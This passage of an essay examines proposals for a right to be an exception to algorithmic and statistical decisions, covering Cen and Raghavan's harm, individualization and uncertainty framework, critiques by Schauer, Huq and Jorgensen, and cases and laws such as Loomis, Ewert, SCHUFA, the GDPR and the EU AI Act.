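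The premises don't establish a duty by themselves either, since people can have bad luck without anyone wronging them. Cen and Raghavan base the duty on dignity, specifically the kind that requires society to respect what is distinctive about each person. They concede that courts have used dignity to support conflicting claims, so they want a narrower right that lawyers and computer scientists can both apply.

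### Harm, individualization and uncertainty

Three factors determine whether a decision respects the right. The first is harm, which sets the standard for the other two. Cen and Raghavan don't say how to measure harm, but it could set a threshold for the decision. For example, if wrongly detaining a defendant is nine times as bad as wrongly releasing one, a judge should detain him only if the probability of misconduct is above 90%.

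The second factor is individualization, which means considering more of the relevant information about a person. A judge who learns at the last minute that a defendant has children to care for can take that into account, whereas most models can use only the kinds of input they were trained on.

But using more details about a person can also leave less evidence, because fewer past cases match. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients and compares each new patient with those who match her exactly. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, with an average of about ten patients in each. Twenty facts give more than a million combinations, and most of them match no patient in the records. This is the reference class problem again, and it is why Cen and Raghavan don't think individualization is enough.

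The third factor is uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two defendants a 92% chance of misconduct, and the judge's threshold for detention is 90%. For the first, the figure comes from 5,000 similar people, so the margin of error is less than one percentage point. For the second, it comes from only 12 similar people, 11 of whom committed misconduct, and the true rate could be as low as 62%. The judge has much better grounds for detaining the first defendant.

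That uncertainty is epistemic, so more records would reduce it. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. However much the official knows about the baby, whether the child will kill depends too much on later events for any available prediction to justify that much harm.

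The framework is harder to apply when both choices could harm someone. If a child-welfare worker presumes that a family is an exception to a high risk score, she may spare innocent parents an investigation or leave a child in danger. *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022), an earlier version of the proposal, describes a right that allows for the effects on other people and the burden on the decision-maker. That is sensible, but it means the presumption in favour of the person can't settle such a case.

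### What invoking the right would involve

The proposal would require an organisation to justify using a model before applying it. The organisation would have to assess the possible harm and show that the model takes enough account of individual differences and that the final decision allows for the remaining uncertainty. If a person makes that decision, the organisation would have to explain the uncertainty to them in a way they can use.

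Someone who objected to a decision could then challenge it. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law:

1. The person shows that the organisation failed to meet one of these requirements.
2. The organisation can answer that it couldn't have done better without a large expense or disproportionate harm to others.
3. The person can still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those costs.

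She doesn't have to prove that the model was wrong about her. A detained defendant, for example, can't show that he would have come to court. Cen and Raghavan also point out that a correct decision can violate the right. If a judge chose sentences by tossing a coin, some would be right, but the method would still be unsuitable for everyone. But a mistake doesn't prove a violation, because even a careful decision-maker sometimes makes mistakes.

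The proposed right doesn't let people cancel a decision just by claiming to be exceptions, and it doesn't ban models from any field. These limits make the proposal more practical, but courts would still have to decide how much certainty is enough for each kind of harm.

### Is there any evidence that isn't about groups?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued against the common view that a decision about someone should depend on evidence about her and not on statistics about others. He argued that generalisations are unavoidable, and that evidence which seems to concern one person depends on them too. What looks like individualized analysis is, in his phrase, "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of two people who call each other "sweetie", which is evidence that they are a couple only because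 people who use such words usually are.

Some philosophers accept this but still see a difference. Liu and Liang argue that judging someone only by group statistics can fail to respect her individuality. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) agrees with Schauer that no evidence can point to only one culprit. It argues that evidence can still be specific to a case, but that a criminal profile is not case-specific and so is no evidence of guilt at all.

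Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, explains one version of the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes it is blue now because it usually is. His friend believes it is blue because she is looking at it. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but there is probably something wrong with the friend's eyesight. Her belief, unlike his, depended on the colour of the screen at that moment.

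If courts convicted people because of the crime rate in their neighbourhood, a resident would run the same risk of conviction whether or not he broke the law, so the threat of punishment wouldn't deter him. But a judge deciding on bail is trying to predict misconduct that hasn't happened yet, so Huq sees no obvious objection to using group statistics for predictions.

Cen and Raghavan ask whether the decision-maker has enough relevant information, given the harm she may do. That information can be statistical, so Schauer's argument, which refutes the demand for evidence free of generalisations, doesn't apply to them.

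### A fair share of the burdens

*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) gives a different account of what is wrong with some statistical decisions. It discusses Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips. The court knew only how much he was carrying when he was caught, so it multiplied that amount by eight to set his sentence. An appeals court asked for more specific evidence. Prosecutors then offered data on other smugglers arrested at the same airport, but the appeals court rejected those too, because they described drug trafficking in general.

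Jorgensen doesn't conclude that courts should avoid statistics. She doesn't think that more personalised decisions are the answer either, since a model with many inputs can fit a sentence closely to a person and still treat him worse. In her view, people have a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. If some people commit crimes, that doesn't justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. A factor used to predict crime must therefore meet three conditions:

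- **Control.** People must be able to avoid the factor deliberately. This excludes age and sex, and also circumstances that people have little real chance of escaping, such as living in a high-crime area.
- **Transparency.** People must be able to find out that the factor counts against them.
- **Burdens.** If using the factor imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, those same people must gain more from it than they lose.

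One objection to transparency is that criminals would learn which factors to avoid. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the factor has little to do with the crime. If people know the police watch for large purchases of a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, and so stop buying it in bulk, bombings become less likely.

Jorgensen's conditions can conflict with Cen and Raghavan's proposal. A judge who wanted a more individualized prediction might ask where a defendant lives and whether he has a job, but Jorgensen would often forbid the judge to count these facts against him. Her conditions can also reduce accuracy. She reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool with up to 137 inputs, did no better than a simple rule based on age and number of previous convictions, and her control condition would exclude age.

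Jorgensen accepts that few predictions of street crime would meet her conditions. She thinks predicting financial crime is more promising, because each offence tends to have more victims and extra scrutiny does less damage to well-off suspects. She is wary of using risk scores even if they serve only to release people who score low. That would mostly help those who were already better off, and reform could become harder once the remaining burdens fell only on people with little political influence.

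These conditions are meant for criminal law and would make little sense in medicine. A doctor has to consider a patient's age even though he can't change it, and she normally does so for his benefit.

### A human reviewer or a better model?

*The right to human decision* lists Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the many governments that have endorsed a right to ask for a human decision, often through ethics guidelines. Huq describes a case that makes such a right attractive. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one official took the trouble to check.

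Huq doubts that this justifies a general right, because reviewers also make mistakes and people without a good case appeal too. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Of the people who appeal, 60 were wrongly refused and 240 rightly refused. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time corrects 48 of the wrong refusals but also reverses 48 of the right ones, so the total number of errors stays the same.

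Appeals reduce the number of errors only if the reviewer is right about the appellants more often than the model was. Here the model was right about 240 of the 300, so the reviewer has to be right more than 80% of the time. The bail study and Meehl's comparisons give little reason to assume that a reviewer would be.

One reply is that the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. Refusing housing to someone who needs it may be much worse than giving it to someone who doesn't qualify. Huq answers that wrongly granted benefits could have gone to someone else in need, and that a mistaken release on bail can lead to a violent crime. So the case for appeals depends on the harm at stake, as Cen and Raghavan say of care in general.

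Appeals may also favour people who already have advantages, since wealth and education make it easier to appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes this point about pupils who appeal their grades, and recommends treating an appeal as a complaint about the whole system, not just about one grade.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the model must not rely on flawed training data, must meet professional standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. If its inputs leave out something important, he would rather improve the model for everyone than correct the result only for those who appeal. He would also keep models out of decisions that require moral judgement or for which there is too little data.

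Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more doubtful about automated decisions. They argue that relying on what can be quantified changes the nature of a decision about a person, because it leaves out qualitative information. But they also note that people often review a model's output badly, so their argument only partly supports human review as a remedy.

The right Huq proposes would have helped the Black patients whose illness the cost-based algorithm underestimated, because a test of the whole system revealed the fault. It does less for someone with a rare combination of traits, whose case hardly affects the results of any test. Huq accepts this, arguing that an error alone doesn't show that anyone has been wronged, since criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But those courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt largely because a conviction does so much harm, and this reasoning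 is close to Cen and Raghavan's position.

Improving the model for everyone also means deciding which exceptions to include. Ari Waldman's 2026 review in Jotwell describes research by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon on how landlords screen tenants. Small landlords often asked applicants to explain a bad record, and some overlooked even serious criminal convictions if the explanation was convincing. Large landlords used screening software, so they had to overlook a given type of problem for every applicant or for none.

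The large landlords tended to excuse problems that had a familiar, sympathetic explanation, such as medical or student debt. They didn't make exceptions for past evictions, because excusing tenants who weren't to blame would have meant excusing the worst tenants too. They also couldn't make an exception if the software didn't distinguish between kinds of problems. Their rules were consistent, but the rules helped the people whose troubles the executives could easily imagine.

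### Laws that require individual consideration

Existing law protects people in some of these ways, but no single rule covers all of them. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder. The main opinion objected that the law treated offenders as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". A court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

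*Woodson* protects individual consideration. It didn't concern a statistical model or data quality, and it didn't abolish mandatory sentences for lesser crimes. Cen and Raghavan see it as a precedent for their view that greater harm requires more attention to the individual. They note that the Supreme Court extended the idea in 2012 to life without parole for juveniles.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied a similar idea to a risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge saw his COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his rights to an individualized sentence and to one based on accurate information, partly because the company that developed COMPAS kept its method secret.

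The court ruled against Loomis, holding that judges may consider a risk score, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. It also required written warnings, including one that the scores use group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. *Loomis* therefore protects individual consideration by a human judge, but does little for data quality beyond warning judges about possible problems.

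The court reasoned that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that checking it wouldn't have told him whether the model suited him, because that also depended on the model's training data. They also cite the criticism that judges can't tell from general warnings how much to discount a score. Figures would be more useful, such as the finding, from an audit Jorgensen cites, that only 20% of the people COMPAS rated as likely to be arrested again for a violent crime actually were.

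### A law that requires human review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on consent, decisions required for a contract, and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

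A company might avoid Article 22 by producing a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have said it made no decision, while the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

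Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment protect human review, but they don't require the training data to include people like the applicant. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. A reviewer who sees only the score and the information behind it may have no way to notice that the applicant is an exception.

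### Laws about the quality of the data

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether prison authorities could rely on risk tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools, including the VRAG and Static-99. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate, and the court held that this duty covers the results of such tools.

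The court held that the prison service had breached its duty because it had known for years about the concern that the tools might be inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners and had kept using them without checking. The court didn't find that the tools were inaccurate. At a minimum, the service had to research their accuracy, and depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for these prisoners. Ewert's constitutional claims failed.

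*Ewert* protects data quality, specifically the validity of a tool for the group it is used on. Like Cen and Raghavan's proposal, it puts the burden of checking on the organisation, so a prisoner doesn't have to prove that his own score is wrong, which he could hardly do. But a tool that proved valid for Indigenous prisoners in general could still be wrong about Ewert.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also protects data quality, but it applies to developers before anyone uses the system. The data for high-risk AI systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and setting for which the system is intended. These requirements address several faults that make a model fail in a new hospital or country.

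A model trained on representative data can still often be wrong about a small group, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't entitle a person to a new decision if the model misjudges her. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
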